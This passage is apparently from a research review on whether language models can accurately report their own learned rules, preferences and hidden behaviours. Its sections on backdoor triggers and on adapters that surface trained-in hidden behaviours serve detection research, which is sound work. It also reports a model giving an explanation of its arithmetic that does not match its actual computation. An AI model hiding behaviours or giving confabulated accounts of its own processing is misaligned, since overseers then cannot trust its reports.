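Across all 15 models, including the three originals, harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the retrained trivia models rated themselves almost harmless while still often giving harmful answers. The high self-ratings of the models trained to answer questions wrongly are also hard to interpret, because calling themselves harmful might be just another wrong answer. This problem does not apply to the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings rose less.

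### Random preferences for condos and refrigerators

A single word such as "risky" is easy to report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught models preferences that were more detailed and impossible to guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

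A character chooses by multiplying each attribute by its weight, adding the results, and taking the option with the higher total. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, and two condos are equal in every other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for height and 0.7 for area, so its total is 72 − 28 = 44. Condo B scores 0.5 and 0.1, so its total is 40 − 4 = 36, and Macbeth chooses A.

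The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were using.

To collect the reports, the researchers showed a model two options in a separate conversation and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute in deciding. It had to reply with only five numbers, without stating its decision, so it could not infer its preferences from a visible choice. They averaged ten replies for each character. The table gives the correlations.

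| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in choices, and the target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported by the original model, and those the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported by the trained model, and those it used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports are a control for common sense. Fine-tuning did not instil the target weights perfectly, so the trained models may have kept some common-sense preferences, such as for high ceilings, and common sense might then have helped them describe their choices. If so, the original models' reports should also have matched those choices, but they barely did.

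Correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 mean that the reports account for about 29% and 25% of the variation in the weights. The models therefore applied the preferences much better than they stated them. Some of the shortfall comes from measurement error, because 50 choices give only an approximate estimate of five weights.

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on correct weight reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The improvement was well outside the margin of error and brought the models' correlation close to 0.80, the highest the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights.

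The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The researchers had the models make choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean shopping for cereal. Training on reports about the original characters raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret than the one for instilled preferences, because common sense about the characters could guide both the choices and the reports.

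### When the reports become accurate

If a model's reports depend on the behaviour it has learned, they should not be accurate before it learns that behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this with a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. They trained Qwen3-14B to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a rare string of characters, and saved copies of the model at five points during training.

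They measured how much more French each copy produced with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then asked each copy 100 general questions about its behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers mentioned switching to French.

| Copies of the model | Backdoor strength | Questions with a correct report |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 10 and 100 | 0.00 and 0.26 | at most 8% |
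| Steps 120, 140 and 160 | 0.70 or higher | more than 50% |

The training data were the same throughout, so the reports seem to depend on what the model had learned and not just on what the data contained. But the success measure is generous, because if the five answers to each question were independent and equally likely to be right, half the questions would count as successes with only 13% of individual answers right.

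These models also had help from a reporting adapter, which the researchers trained separately for each copy. While the model described itself, the adapter pushed the model's internal state towards the state it was in when reading its training prompts. Without an adapter, the fully trained model did not report its backdoor. The experiment therefore shows when the information became available to the adapter, not when the model could state it unaided.

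In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied unaided reports by repeating the character experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which they trained only on choices. They defined a model's *decision performance* as the correlation between the weights it used and the target weights, and its *faithfulness* as the correlation between the weights it used and those it reported. Faithfulness in this sense is a form of rule-behaviour agreement.

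| Qwen3-32B | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model applied its preferences well but would have described them badly if probed. After 3,000 steps, it would have described them accurately, although nobody had trained it to do so. A model that fails a probe at one point in training may therefore pass it later.

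All of the Qwen3 models reached a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the 32-billion-parameter one began to report its new preferences accurately. Lack of capacity does not fully explain the smaller models' failure, because the 14-billion-parameter model's reports became far more accurate when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers instead of all 40. When they trained only the later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or opposed to them. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the layers that produce descriptions to use it.

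The delay also does not always occur. In Gemma 4 31B, decisions and reports either improved together or the reports stayed poor. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before it answered, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. That comparison rests on a single run, but it suggests the model had information about its preferences that it could not report immediately. It may have worked out its preference weights by considering some choices in its reasoning.

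Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the models. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair built on the 1,000-step model and reported inaccurately, while the other built on the 3,000-step model and reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity, where 1 means identical patterns, was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

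This supports the idea that accurate reports share a cause with the choices. But the two groups also differed in how long the underlying model had trained, which could affect the similarity in other ways. Within the 1,000-step model, characters with more similar patterns had more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20. The two groups' scores also overlap too much to tell from a score whether a particular model's report is accurate.

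More training does not always improve a model's reports of its behaviour. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, one of which used words beginning with vowels. They then trained it to behave like that chatbot over seven rounds, increasing the share of such words each time. The model's reports of this behaviour peaked after the second round and then mostly declined, while the behaviour itself kept growing. The researchers suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions. The behaviour may also have interfered with the reports, since a model that avoids words beginning with consonants will struggle to describe anything. Kutsyk and Zieliński had a related problem, so they trained their adapters to describe the French responses in English instead of answering in French. For behaviours that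 affect wording, a rating or multiple-choice question is safer than an open one.

### Does training a model to report reveal knowledge or install a skill?

Training on accurate reports made Plunkett and colleagues' models better at describing their preferences. The training may have helped the models express information they already had, or taught them something new that merely looks like self-knowledge.

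The test on held-out characters supports the first explanation. The second round of training contained no weights for those characters, and the weights were random, so the models could have learned them only from the earlier choices. Some of the gain could still come from learning how to use the scale, for example by giving more negative numbers. One could check this by training another copy on reports with the weights shuffled among the characters, which would teach it how to use the scale but nothing about how reports relate to choices.

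Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that could be attached to any of these copies to make it describe its own behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 new models trained to hide other behaviours. For 50 of them, at least some of the answers described the hidden behaviour correctly.

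The same adapter produced different correct answers in different models, including descriptions of behaviours that were not in its training data. The adapter alone cannot contain those answers, so the information must have come from the models. However, the ability to put that information into words came largely from the adapter. On Qwen3 models of every size, fewer than 10% of answers about behaviours held out of the adapter's training were correct without an adapter. With one, 37.7% were correct for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

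An adapter can also teach a model to report behaviours it does not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested Shenoy and colleagues' method on eight Qwen3-14B models. The method produced a correct report for every question with a model that inserted French phrases into English answers. It produced none with the model that switched to French after a trigger, and at least 99% of those answers described some other unusual behaviour. Over all eight models, 59% of answers described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 29% for Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method. One of the eight models had no hidden behaviour. Every study of trained reporting needs such a model as a control, just as an ordinary probe needs control runs with no rule to find.

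Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide the clearest evidence that training can teach a model a narrow skill in *Strangers to Themselves*. They fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own measured behaviour, such as how often they gave in when a user disputed a correct answer. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but did not improve broadly on other kinds. Models trained to predict overall rates did not get better at predicting their behaviour from the exact test questions.

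The training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they used to do. Experimenters running this kind of study should therefore measure the behaviour again after teaching the model to report it. Blandfort and Pawar think that this kind of training can only install what they call a "declarative lookup", a stored fact that the model retrieves when asked. In their view, a tendency that shows up only across many situations is not represented in any single step of the model's processing, so the model has nothing to base a report on.

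These findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Plunkett and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues mostly asked about behaviours that recent fine-tuning had instilled, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies the models already had. Shenoy and colleagues found signs of the same difference. When they added a hidden behaviour to a model after training the adapter, 22% to 26% of the answers reported it, compared with 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. Recent changes seem easier to report than long-standing traits, although Plunkett and colleagues' result for Jean Valjean and the other new characters is evidence against this.

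On this evidence, training a model to report usually teaches it a skill, and that skill can reveal information that was already in the weights. But practice at writing explanations barely helped the fine-tuned GPT-3 in ArticulateRules. Even when the training works, the model's report does not show that it had verbalised knowledge beforehand. If a model can name its rule only after such training, the original probe's negative result was still correct, and the later success shows only that the information was present.

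### A fine-tuned version of the plural task

None of these studies taught a model an invented plural ending, but their methods would suit one. An experimenter could train five copies of a model on the same nouns, with a different regular plural ending for each copy, such as -ka or -po. If each copy names one of the five endings when asked, but its answer doesn't depend on which ending it was trained on, 20% of the answers will be correct on average, even if all five copies are biased towards -ka because of how it looks. The shuffled codes in the city task follow the same logic.

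The training examples should give the language a name, so that the question can refer to it in a conversation with no examples, but they should never describe the endings. At several points during training, the experimenter should save each copy and measure how often it uses its ending on new nouns and how often it names that ending. Each measurement should be in a separate conversation, because a model that has just written "sepka" can copy the ending from its own answer.

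The experimenter should ask for the ending once with written reasoning switched off and once with it on. If a copy succeeds only with reasoning, the reasoning text may show how. If it writes "one mawg, two mawgka" before answering, it has applied the rule to an example and described the result. If it names -ka immediately, it has either retrieved the ending some other way or worked through an example without writing it down.

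## Testing whether a correct answer is self-knowledge

Suppose that a model writes "sepka", "norgka" and "geedka", and then says that it added -ka because that was the regular ending. The stated rule is correct and predicts the model's answers, but the model could have arrived at it in three ways:

| Source of the answer | What the model does | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Reports the process that produced "sepka" | Its processing during the task |
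| Fresh inference | Rereads the examples and its own answers, and works out the rule when asked | The text of the conversation |
| A guess | Says what a language model, or a person, would probably do in such a task | General knowledge from training |

Changing the examples helps distinguish fresh inference from a guess. If the regular ending is -po in half of the conversations, a model that infers the rule will name -po in that half, while a model that guesses will give much the same answer in both.

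An experimenter can tell recall from a guess by changing the model's behaviour but not the question, for example by training copies of the model on different endings and asking each the same question.

Recall and fresh inference are harder to separate, because both change with the examples. The experimenter has to compare the model with an observer that can read the same text but not the model's internal states. If the observer states the rule equally well, the model's answer is no evidence of recall. For instance, any competent reader of Ma and Xu's 13 paragraphs could have named -ka, so the ten o3-mini runs that named it do not show recall.

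### What an observer could not know

*Privileged access* is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same input would not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a less demanding, "lightweight" definition of introspection. Under this definition, a model introspects if it correctly describes one of its internal states and that state helped to cause the description. In the paper's main example, a model writes a sentence and then uses it to judge whether its temperature, or randomness setting, is high or low.

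In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too broad. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly say whether they have a fever, and the fever helped cause their answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

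In a test of the temperature example, two GPT models and two Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They judged the temperature no more accurately than other models that were given the same sentences.

However, none of the models judged temperature better than chance in this comparison, so it could hardly have shown an advantage for the model that wrote the sentence. The first result is more informative because it shows that the models were judging the sentence's style.

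### Showing the transcript to another model

The same comparison works for a post-task probe. It takes the earlier test of whether a stated rule predicts the model's later answers, and adds an outside reader:

1. After the model has formed ten plurals, copy the conversation and ask in the copy which rule the model was following.
2. Give a different model the same transcript and ask which rule the writer of the answers was following.
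3. Continue the original conversation with new nouns, and count how many of the new plurals each stated rule predicts.

Naming -ka is a poor measure of self-knowledge here, because both models can find it in the examples. Predicting the first model's later answers is a better measure, especially when that model departs from the intended rule in consistent ways, such as using -po after nouns ending in -in.

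The second model should be at least as capable as the first, or it may do worse simply because it reads less well. It should also have the same opportunity to reason in writing. If the first model can still see its earlier reasoning when it answers the probe, the second model needs to see that reasoning too. The second model should not be a fresh copy of the first, because a copy reading the same text would compute nearly the same internal states.

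Small experiments can easily miss a real advantage. Suppose the model's own rule predicts its next answer in 48 of 60 conversations, and the other model's rule predicts that answer in 45. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 20 if we treat the two results as independent. Detecting a true difference of 5 points reliably would take about 1,100 conversations, or fewer if the two models tend to succeed on the same conversations.

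The experimenter can also edit the transcript before asking, for example by replacing every "sepka" with "seppo". If the model then explains why it chose -po, it is describing the transcript, not its own processing. If it objects that it would have written "sepka", that could be self-knowledge, but the model may only have worked out what it would write now.

### Measuring grammar without asking a question

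Most post-task probes have nothing to check a report against except the model's answers. Grammar is different, because researchers can measure a model's preferences directly from the probabilities it gives to words. A *string probability* is the probability that a model would produce a whole sentence, word by word. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the first sentence, the calculation is

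P(sentence) = P(Every) × P(child | Every) × P(has | Every child) × P(studied | Every child has)

where the bar means "given the words so far". The first two factors are the same for both sentences. With invented numbers, suppose that after "Every child" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.05 and "have" a probability of 0.001, and that "studied" then has a probability of 0.002 in the first sentence and 0.001 in the second. The first sentence is (0.05 × 0.002) / (0.001 × 0.001) = 100 times as probable as the second. Researchers usually work with the difference between the logarithms, which is 4.6 here. A positive difference means that the model favours the grammatical sentence.

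Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence measures implicit rule use, since nobody asks the model about grammar. The comparison works best when the two sentences are nearly identical, because length and rare words also lower a sentence's probability.

A metalinguistic question asks the model directly about the same sentences, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" In 2023 Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, the newest from the GPT-3.5 series. The probabilities were generally at least as accurate as the answers to the questions. The answers agreed less with the probabilities when the question was less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a metalinguistic question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical rule.

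Larger models have since become much better at answering such questions. But the disagreement between the two measures also raised the question of whether a model's answers about grammar draw on its own probabilities at all.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each model preferred one sentence of a pair, using both the probabilities it assigned to the sentences and its answers to eight metalinguistic questions. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model.

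Even without privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very different model's. Models trained on similar text agree about many sentences, and a model is most similar to itself. The study therefore needed nearly identical models, such as the OLMo 2 models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. If a model has privileged access, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

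The models answered well above chance, so they understood the questions, but their answers agreed only weakly with their probabilities (Cohen's kappa was about 0.25). For the main test, Song and colleagues kept 294 pairs of sentences on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a twin or of another model in the same family. The predictions were significantly worse only for unrelated models, and the correlation there was just 0.03 lower.

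A second analysis controlled for how similar the models' probabilities were, and again found no advantage for a model predicting itself. A simpler experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, also found no advantage. This experiment included strings of random words, for which neither choice was correct and the models had more room to differ.

This is a careful test, but its null result does not demonstrate that models lack access. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, so the answers accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the probabilities. A small self-advantage would be hard to detect amid so much noise. The most closely matched models also came from only one family, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and all the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Song and colleagues say that larger, closed models might give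 a different result.

### Reading a sentence and producing it

The null result also depends on string probability being a good measure of what a model knows. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is. The paper studies *focus-sensitivity*, which means that stress can change what a sentence says. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" means that she gave her teacher nothing else, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" means that she gave nobody else a book.

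Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind, with contexts that made one sentence the better choice, and tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters. The text showed stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. All the models did better than chance when judged by their probabilities. Small models did worse when asked to choose a sentence, as in earlier studies, but some large ones did much better. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly up to 95.3% of the time, far more often than its probabilities favoured the right sentence.

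Pasternak suggests that models seldom add bold type or capitals without a reason, so their probabilities reflect habits of style as well as knowledge of meaning. To test this, Pasternak marked the stressed words with random symbols, which models are even less likely to write. Accuracy fell on both measures, but generally further for the probabilities. Asking for a choice gave significantly better results than the probabilities in 12 cases, up from 5.

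Pasternak points out that Song and colleagues based their conclusion on null results. Even if they are right, he argues, a model's answers about grammar may draw on the knowledge it uses to interpret text, while string probabilities draw on the knowledge it uses to produce text, so the answers need not be a poor substitute for its "real" knowledge. He loosely compares these two kinds of knowledge to comprehension and production in people.

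The plural task could show the same split. A model might give "sepka" a low probability because the word looks odd, but still choose it over "seppo" when asked which is right. The choice would be evidence of verbalised knowledge, but not a report of how the model itself forms plurals. Noise from stylistic habits could also help explain the weak correlations in the 2025 study, since it would make any advantage over a near-twin harder to detect.

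### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known positive evidence comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about their own answers to hypothetical questions. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of the reply it would give if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

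Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same data. They tested all the models on kinds of task that the training had not included.

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by another model |
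|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage went both ways, so it cannot be explained simply by one model being better at prediction. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Two further results support the same conclusion. In the first, the training examples contained only a model's most likely answer, but on one task Llama also learned to predict how likely its different answers were. Its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for a model trained to predict Llama. In the second, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. On questions where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, although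 nobody had trained it to predict the new ones.

These results show that a model can have information about itself that another model cannot easily learn from examples, but not that it observes its own processing. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models used *self-simulation*, in which a model internally works out that it would write "Fuji" and then identifies the second letter. This would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, because a model cannot work out a whole story before producing its first word.

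Self-simulation is closer to repeating the task than to remembering how it was done. In the plural task, a model could use self-simulation to predict that it would write "fluggitka" without knowing why. A model could therefore do better than an outside observer in the transcript test and still have no memory of the process behind its earlier answers.

Song and colleagues raise a different objection in their grammar study, that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and either might have predicted a very similar model as well as it predicted itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position, accepting that models are better at modelling themselves and attributing this to each model's privileged access to the concepts it has learned. But it does not treat the results as evidence that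 models are aware of their own processing.

Even the advantage is not general. When the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user questioned it, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Later studies are divided too:

- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their internal workings did this better than other models trained to explain them, including more capable ones.
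- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families. This held even for the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning first. Models from other families are not near-twins, however.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

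*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. A result on one kind of question therefore does not carry over to another. For example, predicting a single character well would not make a model's account of its plurals more credible.

If a model's weights are open, an experimenter could run a test that should be harder to pass by self-simulation. They could push the model's internal state towards the ending -po while it forms the plurals, then stop pushing and ask how it chose them. The model would answer once with the internal states it computed during the task, and once after rereading exactly the same text from the beginning. If the two reports differed, the difference would have to come from something that was not in the text.

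### Access without self-monitoring

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. The report must also come from what they call *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own task-related states, such as "my answer was a guess".

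The second condition is stricter than it may seem. Every answer a language model gives depends on its internal states. This includes its judgment of whether a film review is positive, which nobody regards as introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple mechanism that reports "my activations were altered" whenever one internal quantity passes a threshold. Its reports could be very accurate without the mechanism representing anything about the model's own processing.

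They then re-examined studies that had seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal state. They showed the model sentences labelled by group and had it label new ones. The model's success suggested that it could read its own state.

Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the same labels from only the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them. The classifier could not use the internal state in question, yet it was at least as accurate as the model. They also tested the model on labels derived from an arbitrary direction in its internal state, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences. These labels were still facts about the model's state, but its accuracy fell almost to the score from always choosing the more common label.

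A second study asked models to classify conflicts between their knowledge and their prompt, such as a prompt claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time.

Input-only classifiers would be just as useful for a post-task probe. In Ma and Xu's plural task, a program that finds the most frequent ending would output -ka every time. If a program this simple gives the rule as well as the model does, the experimenter doesn't need to show the transcript to another model.

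Singh and colleagues also examined an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*. Researchers added a concept such as "bread" directly to a Claude model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because the concept is absent from the text, a correct answer requires privileged access. But the experiment compared altered runs only with normal ones, so the model might have detected only that something was unusual.

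To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added runs in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its internal state. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell altered runs from normal ones, but they also reported injected thoughts in many of the new runs. Even when the question listed both kinds of interference, the models could not tell them apart. Anthropic's model, which was not available for this test, might have done better.

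Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an inferential definition of introspection is easier to meet. On this view, people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued about the causes of behaviour. A model that reads its own transcript and correctly infers that it used -ka would have introspected, even if another model could have drawn the same inference.

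This is a reasonable use of the word, and it fits some of what people do, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. If the model infers its report from the transcript, another reader can give an equally good report, so the model's deserves no extra trust.

### What the circuits did

Researchers can sometimes check a model's report against its computation. In 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 when it gave the answer immediately. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, while the other used the 6 and the 9 to find its last digit. Together they determine the answer, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

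When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school. *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025), a blog post about the work, quotes the start of its explanation: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1". The researchers had found no such steps in the circuits. One would expect this explanation from a model that was trained on many descriptions of addition and gave the usual one.

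Comparing the stated rule with the behaviour would not have revealed this, because carrying predicts 95 and every other correct sum. The transcript test would have been more useful. Another model that saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would probably have given the same explanation, which would have shown that the first model's explanation was no evidence of self-knowledge.

The circuit only partly describes how one model does one kind of sum, and other models may add differently. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for carries inside versions of Olmo 3 7B. A simple classifier could read from the model's internal state whether a column had a carry. But when Dalton changed the parts of that state that seemed to hold the carry, the answer rarely changed as expected. One method produced the predicted sum in 12.5% of 64 problem pairs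 in the fully trained model, and another never did.

A model can therefore contain information about a carry that does not determine its answer. The failed interventions show that finding the right information inside a model is not enough to confirm its report. They do not prove that the model ignored the carry, since Dalton may have changed the wrong parts.

The result was different when the model wrote out its working before answering. Dalton blocked later steps from using particular statements, and blocking statements about carries changed the fully trained model's predictions more than blocking random statements. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a carry that the model writes down during a sum can affect the sum.

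Atkinson and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. They call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes, and count it as introspection only if it is also accurate. In their models that reported learned preferences accurately, the added weights that mattered most for choosing and for reporting were both concentrated around layer 38 of 64. In the models that reported inaccurately, the weights for reporting again peaked at layer 38, but those for choosing peaked at layer 49.

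They then tested this by switching off most of the added weights, keeping only those that mattered most for one task, and measuring how much of the training's effect on the other task remained. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many groups of weights as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. Choosing and reporting therefore seem to rely on some of the same weights in these models, but the experiment tested preferences instilled by fine-tuning, not a rule learned from a prompt.

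Some of the accurate models showed little overlap between the two tasks. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences correctly but through a process unconnected with its choices.
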